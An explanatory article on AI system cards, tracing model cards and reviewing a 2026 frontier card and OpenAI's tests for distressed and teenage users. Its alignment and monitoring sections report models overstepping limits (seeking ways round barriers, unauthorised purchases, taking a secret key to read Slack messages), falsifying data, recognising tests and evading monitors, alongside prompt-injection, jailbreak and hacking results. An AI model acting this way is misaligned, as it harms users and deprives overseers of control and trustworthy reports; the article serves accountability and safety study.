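# System cards: published safety testing of AI models and its use for consumer and child-facing products

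## What a system card is and how the practice began

OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, published an account of the dangers it saw in its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5 and the protections it had added. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the new version allows more realistic pictures than the one before, which without protections could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual images of real people. The company has protections on both the user's written request and the image itself. It also uses classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, to catch material such as sexual content involving a minor. The contents list of OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, gives a fair idea of what else a reader can expect: the training data and how the company filtered it, the rules for users, the specific risks,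 testers' attempts to break the product, and the safety evaluations.

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes a released model or product, its safeguards, its safety tests and their results. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as a filter, an estimate of the user's age or an alert to a parent, rather than good behaviour trained into the model itself. The developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it. As Samadi (2026) points out in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, companies therefore control the documents that outsiders use to scrutinise them.

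The model card is an older and usually shorter document that describes one trained model's intended uses, performance and limits. Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" inconsistently. Samadi notes that Google often uses "model card" for documents that contain a good deal of system-level safety information. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes, which *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) treats as system cards under a different name.

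### The model card proposal

The practice goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a proposal by nine researchers, eight of them at Google. They posted it in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, so many later writers date it to 2019. The proposal responded to a series of embarrassing failures. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. People discovered faults like these only after the models were in use, because makers gave buyers little or no information about performance. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, had long supplied datasheets with the results of standard tests.

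"Model Cards for Model Reporting," by Mitchell and colleagues, proposed a one- to two-page record in nine parts and included a sample for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Part of the card | What the developer should give | In the smile-detector card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Maker, date, version, type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
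| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, descriptions for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may change performance | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting; the tests cover gender and age only |
| Metrics | Measures of error, and why these | Four error rates, with confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test set and the reason for choosing it | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
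| Training data | The same detail, where possible | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by gender, by age, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type; only two gender classes |

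The seventh part was central to the proposal. Overall, each of the smile detector's four error rates was between 4% and 14%. Reporting only these overall rates would have hidden a problem with older men. When the program labelled one of them as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for any other group.

The first sample card already showed a gap between the people a product is for and the people its maker tested it on. Mitchell and colleagues described the detector as "particularly intended for younger audiences", but the test photographs showed celebrities whom annotators had sorted into young and old by appearance. A parent could not have learned from the card how well the detector worked on children's faces.

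A second sample card compared two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian"; version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs updating with every release. They hoped readers would include engineers choosing between models, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They acknowledged that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They therefore wanted other checks as well, including third-party audits.

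In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) call model cards an industry norm and report that most of the two million or more models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have some documentation. But Sidhpurwala and colleagues, writing when the platform held 1.7 million models, found the documentation incomplete for over half. Developers at first documented their models voluntarily, though François and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act is now writing similar requirements into law.

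### Meta's explanations and OpenAI's test reports

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, published its first system card on 23 February 2022, a prototype covering how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains why Meta introduced a new kind of document. Such a product combines many models with ordinary software and human reviewers, and the same model can do different jobs. For example, a program that recognises what is in a photograph may help to flag harmful posts in one place and to recommend entertaining ones in another, and a reader could not learn from its model card which job it was doing.

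An accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, proposed a diagram of the whole system, links to a model card for each component, and a demonstration that follows one example through every step, all intended for both experts and ordinary users. It also anticipated two problems that have persisted: the system keeps changing after it has been described, and a detailed description can help attackers.

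In June 2023 Meta's president of global affairs announced 22 system cards, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram by Meta's count. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (Clegg, 2023) presented them as a way to give people without deep technical knowledge some insight into how content is ranked and some control over it.

Meta's current feed card, *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, is a good example. The system gathers posts from the accounts a person follows and removes those that break the rules. A lightweight model then selects roughly 700 posts. Further models predict what the person will do with a post, such as share it or stay on it for more than ten seconds, and the system scores about 500 posts and puts them in order. The card also explains how to mute an account or switch to a chronological feed. It gives no test results, such as how many rule-breaking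 posts get past the removal step, and no information on whether the feed works differently for a fourteen-year-old.

OpenAI meanwhile used the same name for a different kind of document. The company let a limited number of trusted users try DALL·E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). The document for that preview was titled "Risks and Limitations", but its file name was "system-card", as a link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, the developers named disinformation, explicit content, and gender and racial bias among the risks.

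According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had previously let selected companies make commercial use of GPT-3, an earlier language model, while scholars were still probing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on the company's policy team, conceded to the journalist that this order might have to change for future models.

The card for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, is the one that most resembles what companies publish today. OpenAI credits Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's prototype and its own DALL·E 2 document in a footnote to the *GPT-4 System Card*. The card was much longer than the proposal had envisioned. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *GPT-4* put it at 60 pages.

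OpenAI compared GPT-4-early, a version of the model that could follow instructions but had only minimal safety measures, with GPT-4-launch, the version for the public. The difference between them gives an idea of what the safety work achieved. From August 2022 the company recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to education, for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or product misbehave, as an attacker or a reckless user might. Red-teamers work by hand and follow their hunches, which helps them find failures nobody had thought of but makes it hard to establish how common those failures are. OpenAI also admitted that its selection of experts was biased, since most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and many had advanced degrees or industry experience.

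To count failures, OpenAI wrote sets of prompts meant to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and other forbidden content, then used classifiers and human reviewers to sort the answers. It used GPT-4 to judge answers for one kind of invented fact. A model used this way is called an autograder. It grades another model's answer, often against a written rubric. OpenAI did something similar in training, where GPT-4 was given a request, a reply and a set of rules, and sorted the reply into classes such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a safe answer. Autograders make it inexpensive to run the same test on every new version of a model. But an autograder that misapplies a rule will probably repeat the mistake across many conversations, so it matters whether people have checked a sample of its grades.

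In testing, GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On a public set of sentence openings, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It also followed the company's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. These figures compare two models on chosen prompts, some of them written to provoke failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will meet a harmful answer. OpenAI warned that the card was not comprehensive, that it had cherry-picked the printed examples, and that users could still get around the protections. The card lists twelve main risks, from invented facts to weapons and economic disruption, and none is specifically about children.

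A new model can also score worse than the previous one, which is called a regression. Suppose the old model followed a rule in 190 of 200 test conversations (95%) and the new one followed it in 184 (92%). Chance alone could easily produce that gap. With 20,000 conversations, the same three-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for confidence intervals for this reason, and a regression is hard to interpret if a company reports it without one or without the number of conversations.

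The term "system card" has two senses. Meta's cards explain to Instagram users how the feed works and which settings change it, while OpenAI's describe what happened when people tried to make the model do harm. Even a clear explanation of how a chatbot works is no evidence that it will treat a distressed fifteen-year-old well. That evidence has to come from testing, so from here on "system card" means a test report.

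### Testing a model and testing a product

Even a good test report may cover only the model and not the product people use. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that Google had published a model card for its language model PaLM 2 but, at the time of writing, nothing equivalent for Bard, the public chat service that ran on it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues borrow a common comparison, in which the model is an engine and the product is the car. The other parts of the product need testing too.

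A company might offer the same model in three ways. The most basic is a programming interface, which lets another firm's software send text to the model and receive text back. That firm must supply most of the surrounding protections. The second is a chatbot for adults, where the company adds its own standing instructions to the model, filters for messages and answers, and some monitoring for abuse. The third is a teen mode, where the company first has to work out that the user is under 18, then apply stricter instructions and filters, and in some cases alert a parent.

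Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself. A tester using the programming interface can judge only the model's reply. In the teen mode, a filter might stop a poor reply, or the alert to her parents might never arrive even though the reply was excellent. She might also have given a false age. Unless the company's age estimate catches it, she is then talking to the adult chatbot and none of the extra protections apply.

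An invented example shows how much the age estimate can matter. In 100 test conversations on sensitive subjects, a model that has been told the user's age breaks the rules for teenagers 4 times, and a filter stops 3 of those, so 1 gets through. Suppose the age estimate identifies only 80% of teenagers. The other 20% get the adult chatbot, which is not set up to follow the stricter rules and breaks them in 30 of 100 conversations. If all teenagers have the same number of conversations, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. The test of the model showed 4%, and a test of the teen mode with correctly labelled accounts would have shown 1%. Errors in the age estimate, which neither test examined, account for 6 of the 6.8 points.

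*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole system from one component examined in isolation. OpenAI was aware of the problem in 2023, when it observed in the GPT-4 card that the words "I will kill you" may be acceptable in a story but are plainly undesirable in a chatbot designed for children, so no setting of the model alone can be right for both. For the same reason, it counted usage rules, access controls and monitoring as parts of the system.

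The two kinds of test also suit different testers. A developer can examine the model, the filter and the age estimate separately to find out which failed. An outsider with an ordinary account sees only what appears on the screen or the parent's phone. This is closer to what a family would experience, but when an alert does not arrive, the outsider usually cannot tell whether the system failed to detect the danger, misjudged the user's age or never sent it.

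## What a frontier system card contains: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its system card on 3 September 2026. Astra is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and runs in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly reports tests of the model, with some tests of the protections around it. It compares most scores with those of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

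OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. It names five outside testers and mentions four more private firms without naming them.

| Outside tester | What it tested | Result for Astra | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, a security company | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads while working | Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time over 15 attempts (Sol: 27.0%) | A selected set of 1,810 attacks |
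| UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Whether the model attacks targets outside its task in simulated hacking exercises | It did in 60 of 499 runs where the rules left internet use unclear, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly | The model often suspected a simulation |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task (Sol: 36 of 100) | Three days of testing |
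| SecureBio, a non-profit | Refusal of dangerous biology requests, among other things | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse (Sol: 66.2%) and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones (Sol: 99%) | Other models judged the partial refusals |
| Irregular, a security lab | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges (Sol: 34) | Solved none of the seven hardest |
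| Four unnamed private firms | Ways round the safeguards | Found none serious enough to count | OpenAI set the criteria |

These testers depended on OpenAI for access. Apollo, for example, could not read Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's with an older model's.

### Training data and internal use

The part on training data is only a few sentences long. OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It then used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards better outputs, to teach the model to reason before it answers. The card names no dataset and gives no quantities. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for much more detail in 2018. A parent cannot find out from the card whether children's conversations went into the training.

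The next part covers OpenAI's own use of the model before release. It describes precautions, which outsiders have to take on trust, rather than test results. Earlier models had misbehaved during difficult hacking exercises, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, and did so again when it realised how capable Astra might be. It encrypted the saved copies of the model and limited who could open them. Software monitored all work in which the model used tools and could alert staff to stop it. The model also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within the limits people have set, before most staff could use it.

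### Harmful requests and attempts to get round refusals

To test how Astra handles harmful requests, OpenAI uses conversations modelled on real use and chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The score is the share of replies that stay within the company's policies. The model runs without the product's filters, and as with GPT-4, the scores don't show how often ordinary users get bad answers. Astra scored at least as well as Sol. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything.

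One set of test conversations covers self-harm and violence, where the model has to recognize danger from the whole exchange because no single message reveals it. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, and reports significant gains on all of them. The same part of the card includes the tests for users under 18, where Astra beat Sol in all six categories.

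The card also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. Astra refused 98.2% of the jailbreaks seeking help with the most severe biological harms, compared with 10.3% for Sol. For hacking, Astra refused 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and Sol 59.0%. These gaps overstate the general improvement, because OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. As a check, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program not used in Astra's training. The fixed set of prompts covers biology, violence and hacking, so a parent cannot use it to judge how well Astra resists attempts to talk it into sexual role-play.

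Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to get a model working for somebody else to follow them. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, a 0.21% failure rate would give an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Gray Swan's 8.5% comes from a different set of attacks and allows for repeated attempts, so it is more useful to anyone considering letting the model read their email.

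### Health and factual errors

OpenAI tests health answers on HealthBench, a public benchmark it created that awards points for meeting rubric criteria. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so the company subtracts some for length. On the version for clinicians, Astra's raw score was 68.2 out of 100 and its answers averaged 3,185 characters. The penalty is 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, or about 3.5 points here, so Astra's adjusted score was 64.7. Sol scored 60.5 by the same method.

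The gain was smaller on the general version, from 57.0 to 58.3, and both models scored 95.5 on a version called Consensus. OpenAI believes the general benchmark is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. In this part, the company also reports improvement in simulated conversations with users in distress.

To test for factual errors, OpenAI took conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a mistake, removed identifying details and had Astra answer. It counted how often Astra's answers contained any error and how often they repeated the reported mistake. Astra did substantially better on both counts.

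### Alignment and monitoring

Alignment, broadly, is whether a model does what its users and developers intend, even when a shortcut would be faster. OpenAI wrote several new alignment tests for this card. In one, the model meets a barrier it should respect, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, the models worked in simulated email, sales and web-browsing programs. Without special instructions about asking for approval, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant runs and Sol in 38.0%. With the instructions that users get by default, the rates were 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol.

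The largest test replayed 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. Each model took over at the last step, with simulated tools, and OpenAI's monitoring system graded the severity of its actions from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73. That gap is too large to put down to chance, although both counts are a tiny share of the tasks. The examples OpenAI prints are still fairly alarming. In one, somebody asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

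OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but the outside testers were more reserved. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra to be substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

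Monitorability is how well one model, acting as a monitor, can work out what another model did. OpenAI gives the monitor the other model's written reasoning, its actions or both, asks a question such as whether the model cheated, and compares the answer with the truth. Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. In tests where Astra was told to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

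OpenAI released the model despite this decline because the alignment tests showed that it kept to restrictions better than Sol did. This argument is uncomfortable because Astra can often recognise when it is being tested, and testers mostly find that out by reading its reasoning, which has become less informative.

### From a hacking test to the decision to release

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of older cards, proposes a good test, which is that an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Astra's cybersecurity rating is worth tracing this way because it is the card's most serious finding and OpenAI released the model anyway.

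The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on which risks to test for and what to do when a model reaches a threshold. Under it, OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, below High for the ability to improve AI, and Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general instruction. The definition is public, but the card doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or exactly what makes a system "hardened", OpenAI's word for well-protected.

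The evidence starts with ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets five attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack, and a grader looks for 16 signs of progress. A model that shows eight of them scores 50% for that flaw, and one that can run arbitrary code scores 100%. Astra averaged 100%. OpenAI warns that this score may overstate Astra's ability because the model's training data may have included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled.

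So the company built a second set from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra's best success rate on this set was 31.5%, which is more believable than 100% but harder to check because the set is private. Outsiders could build a similar set from public reports, but they would need special access to the model to run the test, since the released product blocks most work of this kind.

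Both sets start from known flaws, but the definition requires unknown ones. OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra look for new flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and confirmed its results, but gave it no hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack to the official release. On the operating system, it found a way to raise its own privileges within 12 hours. OpenAI told the makers about the flaws and withholds the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched. The secrecy is justified, but it means the public cannot check the most important evidence for the rating.

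Irregular's results are the nearest thing to an outside check. Its successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems at odds with what OpenAI's own experts found. The two may have chosen different targets, allowed different amounts of time or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI does not explain the difference or how it weighed the two results, but it took the cautious course and accepted the more worrying one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out the Critical level. By 3 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met it.

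The biology rating is easier to follow because OpenAI sets numerical thresholds for it, though these also involve judgement. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the threshold of 80%. But the model had refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what the model knows. Counting them this way raised the score to 90%, above the threshold.

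Because OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it had to protect against both malicious users and damage the model might do without being asked. To guard against malicious users, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. One program monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while another program checks it. A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a slower model decides whether to block the reply. To guard against unrequested damage, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to most outside use of the model with tools. It admits that this monitoring can miss things or intervene only after the harm has happened.

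Much of the protection depends on who the user is. Before the release, OpenAI said it would first limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model still has the dangerous ability, so the public's safety depends partly on how well OpenAI checks the people it approves.

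OpenAI reports that previously known jailbreaks failed against Astra's safeguards, and that its search for new ones found some that worked, which it then addressed. In OpenAI's own evaluation on chats drawn from real use, Astra's average score for handling hacking requests safely was 0.970 out of 1, down from 0.983 for Sol. OpenAI gives no confidence interval for this drop. Safeguards are the easiest part of the chain to check because outsiders can test refusals on the finished product.

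In the last step, an internal Safeguards Report went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI publishes a summary of the report, without details that might help attackers. It does not publish the recommendation or any disagreement about it, and it does not say what would have made the safeguards insufficient. Outsiders can follow the evidence in some detail, but they have to trust the company on the decision itself.

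### Severe risks and everyday users

By a rough character count, the assessment under the safety framework makes up 43% of the card's main text, excluding the appendices. Monitorability makes up 24% and alignment 17%. The parts closest to everyday use, which cover harmful requests, health and factual errors, make up about 8%. Severe risks and the control of the model therefore take up roughly ten times as much space as everyday use. The division is not perfectly clean, since the tests for unauthorised purchases, which can happen to anyone, come under alignment.

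OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published with the card, has a similar balance. Only the last of its seven points mentions users under 18, in its final sentence.

The number of pages is a poor measure of effort, and a model that can break into operating systems is a danger to families too. The difference in who did the testing matters more. All five named outside testers worked on security, biology, alignment or monitorability. OpenAI names none for its tests of self-harm, health advice, factual errors or the treatment of minors, so the card has only the company's own results on the subjects that matter most to a parent.

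### How Anthropic and Google arrange the same material

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is for everyone and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. The card's contents, as listed in Mowshowitz's review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), follow a different order from OpenAI's. Both cards start with training, but Anthropic's next covers the tests under its safety framework, then cybersecurity, then safeguards and ordinary harmful requests. It also has a section for a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic also assesses the model's welfare, which OpenAI's Astra card does not cover.

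Both companies' cards are very long. OpenAI's is a web page with 99 figures and 36 tables, including the appendices. Anthropic's card for its previous version ran to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an earlier review on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

Google splits the material across three kinds of document. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" and lists one for Gemini 4 Argon. The cards summarise the results of Google DeepMind's frontier tests, and separate safety reports give them in full. The thresholds are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A short card is easier to read, but readers may have to consult other documents for details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, for instance, refers them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more on the model's limitations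 and acceptable uses.

The companies also differ in what they withhold. OpenAI does not publish the names of the products Astra broke into, the details of its biological attack scenarios or the full Safeguards Report, saying that publishing them could help attackers. That reason does not obviously apply to the names of the four private firms. Google has been less open about its testers. Reviewing its Gemini 3 documents, Mowshowitz complained that Google did not name any of the outside organisations, so nobody could ask them to confirm the basic facts.

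Cards also change after publication. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that model cards "may be updated from time-to-time", but Google's public list gives only one date for each card, such as 13 October 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic and OpenAI keep dated logs of changes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic recorded that it had corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The correction matters because the two versions have different safeguards.

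OpenAI's log for Astra had entries on three dates in September. On the 22nd, the company revised the model's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test wrongly. It did not print the old scores beside the new ones, so only a reader who had saved the earlier page could tell how much they had changed. The same day, it added results from slightly updated alignment tests. In one test, Sol tried to get round a blocked command 5% of the time in the original version and 7.3% in the updated version. Both figures are now on the same page, so a score quoted from the card is ambiguous without the version of the test.

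## OpenAI's published tests for users in distress and users under 18

OpenAI expanded its system cards in stages to cover harms to ordinary users. The company warned about emotional reliance on its models in 2024, began measuring it in October 2025, and published its first scores for teenagers in August 2026. Some of those scores fell sharply two months later.

### From a warning to a measurement

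GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, could hold a spoken conversation in a lifelike voice. In the system card that August, OpenAI warned that people might treat the model as a person and come to depend on it emotionally. Some early testers had talked to it as if they shared a bond, such as by saying it was their last day together. OpenAI thought the subject needed more study but published no score for it, so readers of the next card had no earlier score to compare against.

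Later research supported the warning. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026), a summary of research on 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, reports that signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the model caused the attachment. The researchers also found emotional engagement in at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, a later model, and contrasted this with OpenAI's estimate of 1.9%. But OpenAI was estimating how often people use ChatGPT in this way, not how often they complain about it. The figures could both be right, since a small share of use can produce a large share of complaints if those users care a lot.

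On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first scores for emotional reliance in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The addendum compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from 15 August and one from 3 October. Between the two versions, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help the model recognise signs of distress, respond with care and point people towards real-world help.

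OpenAI already had tests for self-harm and wrote two new sets of test conversations, one on emotional reliance and one on mental health. In the emotional reliance set, an answer fails if it breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health set covers conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. An automated grader marks the answers, and the score is the share that do not break the relevant rule. Changes are easier to compare using the failure rate, which is 1 minus the score.

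| Test | Score, 15 August | Score, 3 October | Failures | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 49.3% to 2.4% | 95% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 72.7% to 7.4% | 90% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 12.6% to 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 19.5% to 11.0% | 44% |

The August model broke the rules in almost three quarters of the mental health conversations, which is a bad result even on a hard test. The public learned of this result only after OpenAI had replaced the model, because the test did not exist when the model came out.

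The improvement is probably real, but the choice of conversations makes it look larger than it is, because OpenAI built the new sets around cases its existing models were handling badly. If an exam contains only questions that last year's class got wrong, this year's class will probably do better on it even if it knows no more overall, because the exam leaves out whatever this year's class finds difficult. Similarly, the October model may have had weaknesses of its own that nobody had yet collected.

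The update also slightly raised the rate of invented answers, from 49% to 52%, on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions.

### What fell by 65 to 80%

OpenAI's main claim for the October 2025 update was that it reduced responses that "fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". This is a percentage of the older model's failing responses, and it does not measure how common they were. If the older model gave 100 such responses in a set of conversations, the newer one would give between 20 and 35 in the same set, whether the set contained a thousand conversations or ten million.

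In the table, the two new tests show falls of more than 80% and the two self-harm tests show falls of less than 65%, so the claim of 65% to 80% must rest on other data or on a different standard. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that the claimed figures come from OpenAI's internal evaluations and from clinicians' reviews. The standard does look different. A cold or useless answer to a grieving user could follow every rule and pass the autograder but still fall short of what OpenAI wants.

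The addendum doesn't say how many answers the 65–80% range is based on, what share of them clinicians reviewed, or what the failure rate was before the update. The table is therefore a better source for how the model changed. Its self-harm results are sobering because failures fell by less than half.

According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI also said that it would now treat emotional overreliance as a safety issue and expect its future models to meet the same standard. The later scores can therefore fairly be judged against that promise.

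### The rules for teenagers

Before OpenAI could test whether a model treats teenagers properly, it had to define proper treatment. It did so in December 2025 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which added the Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The principles apply to users aged 13 to 17. Under them, a model should put a teenager's safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, and neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

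Under the principles, the model should take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, graphic content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and disordered eating. The principles also cover requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI describes all this as intended behaviour, so it is not evidence of what the model does.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It automatically places users in this version if they state an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). At the same time, OpenAI tightened its rules, so ChatGPT must now avoid romantic language with teenagers and must not encourage them to rely on it or suggest that it is conscious or can feel. OpenAI also announced that its system cards would now include under-18 evaluations, which test whether a model follows these stricter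 rules.

Because the rules for teenagers are stricter, an answer that passes the test for an adult user can fail it for a teenager. For example, a mildly romantic reply may be acceptable when an adult asks ChatGPT to play a love interest in a story, but the same reply to a fifteen-year-old breaks the rule against romantic role-play.

### How the under-18 tests work

OpenAI published the first under-18 scores on 6 August, twelve days before the launch, in its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026). The card covers two models, Sol and the smaller Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT.

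OpenAI takes the test conversations from some of the most challenging examples in real use, including adversarial ones in which the user tries to get an answer the rules forbid. The company ran all its safety tests for this card at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most people use ChatGPT that way. The scores measure how well each model followed the standards for teenagers.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
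|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and services, dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

Eating disorders were the weakest category. Both new models failed about one in five of these conversations, compared with more than one in three for a predecessor. Emotional reliance was the only category in which both new models scored lower than the June model, though only slightly.

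The "sexual/minors" row among the card's general tests is easy to confuse with the under-18 category. It appears to concern sexual material about children, whoever asks for it, while the under-18 category concerns what the model gives to teenage users. Because the tests measure different things, Sol's scores of 0.922 on the general test and 0.971 on the under-18 one are not interchangeable.

OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the new models and the GPT-5.5 versions in the August results, which is puzzling because Sol's eating disorder score was 17 points above the June model's. By the usual calculation, a gap that large would not be statistically significant only if each model had answered fewer than about 50 conversations. But two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.637 and 0.635 in the same category. Those scores are too close together for a test of 50 conversations,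 in which one extra failure would change the score by 0.020. If every version answered the same number of conversations, that number must have been more than 330.

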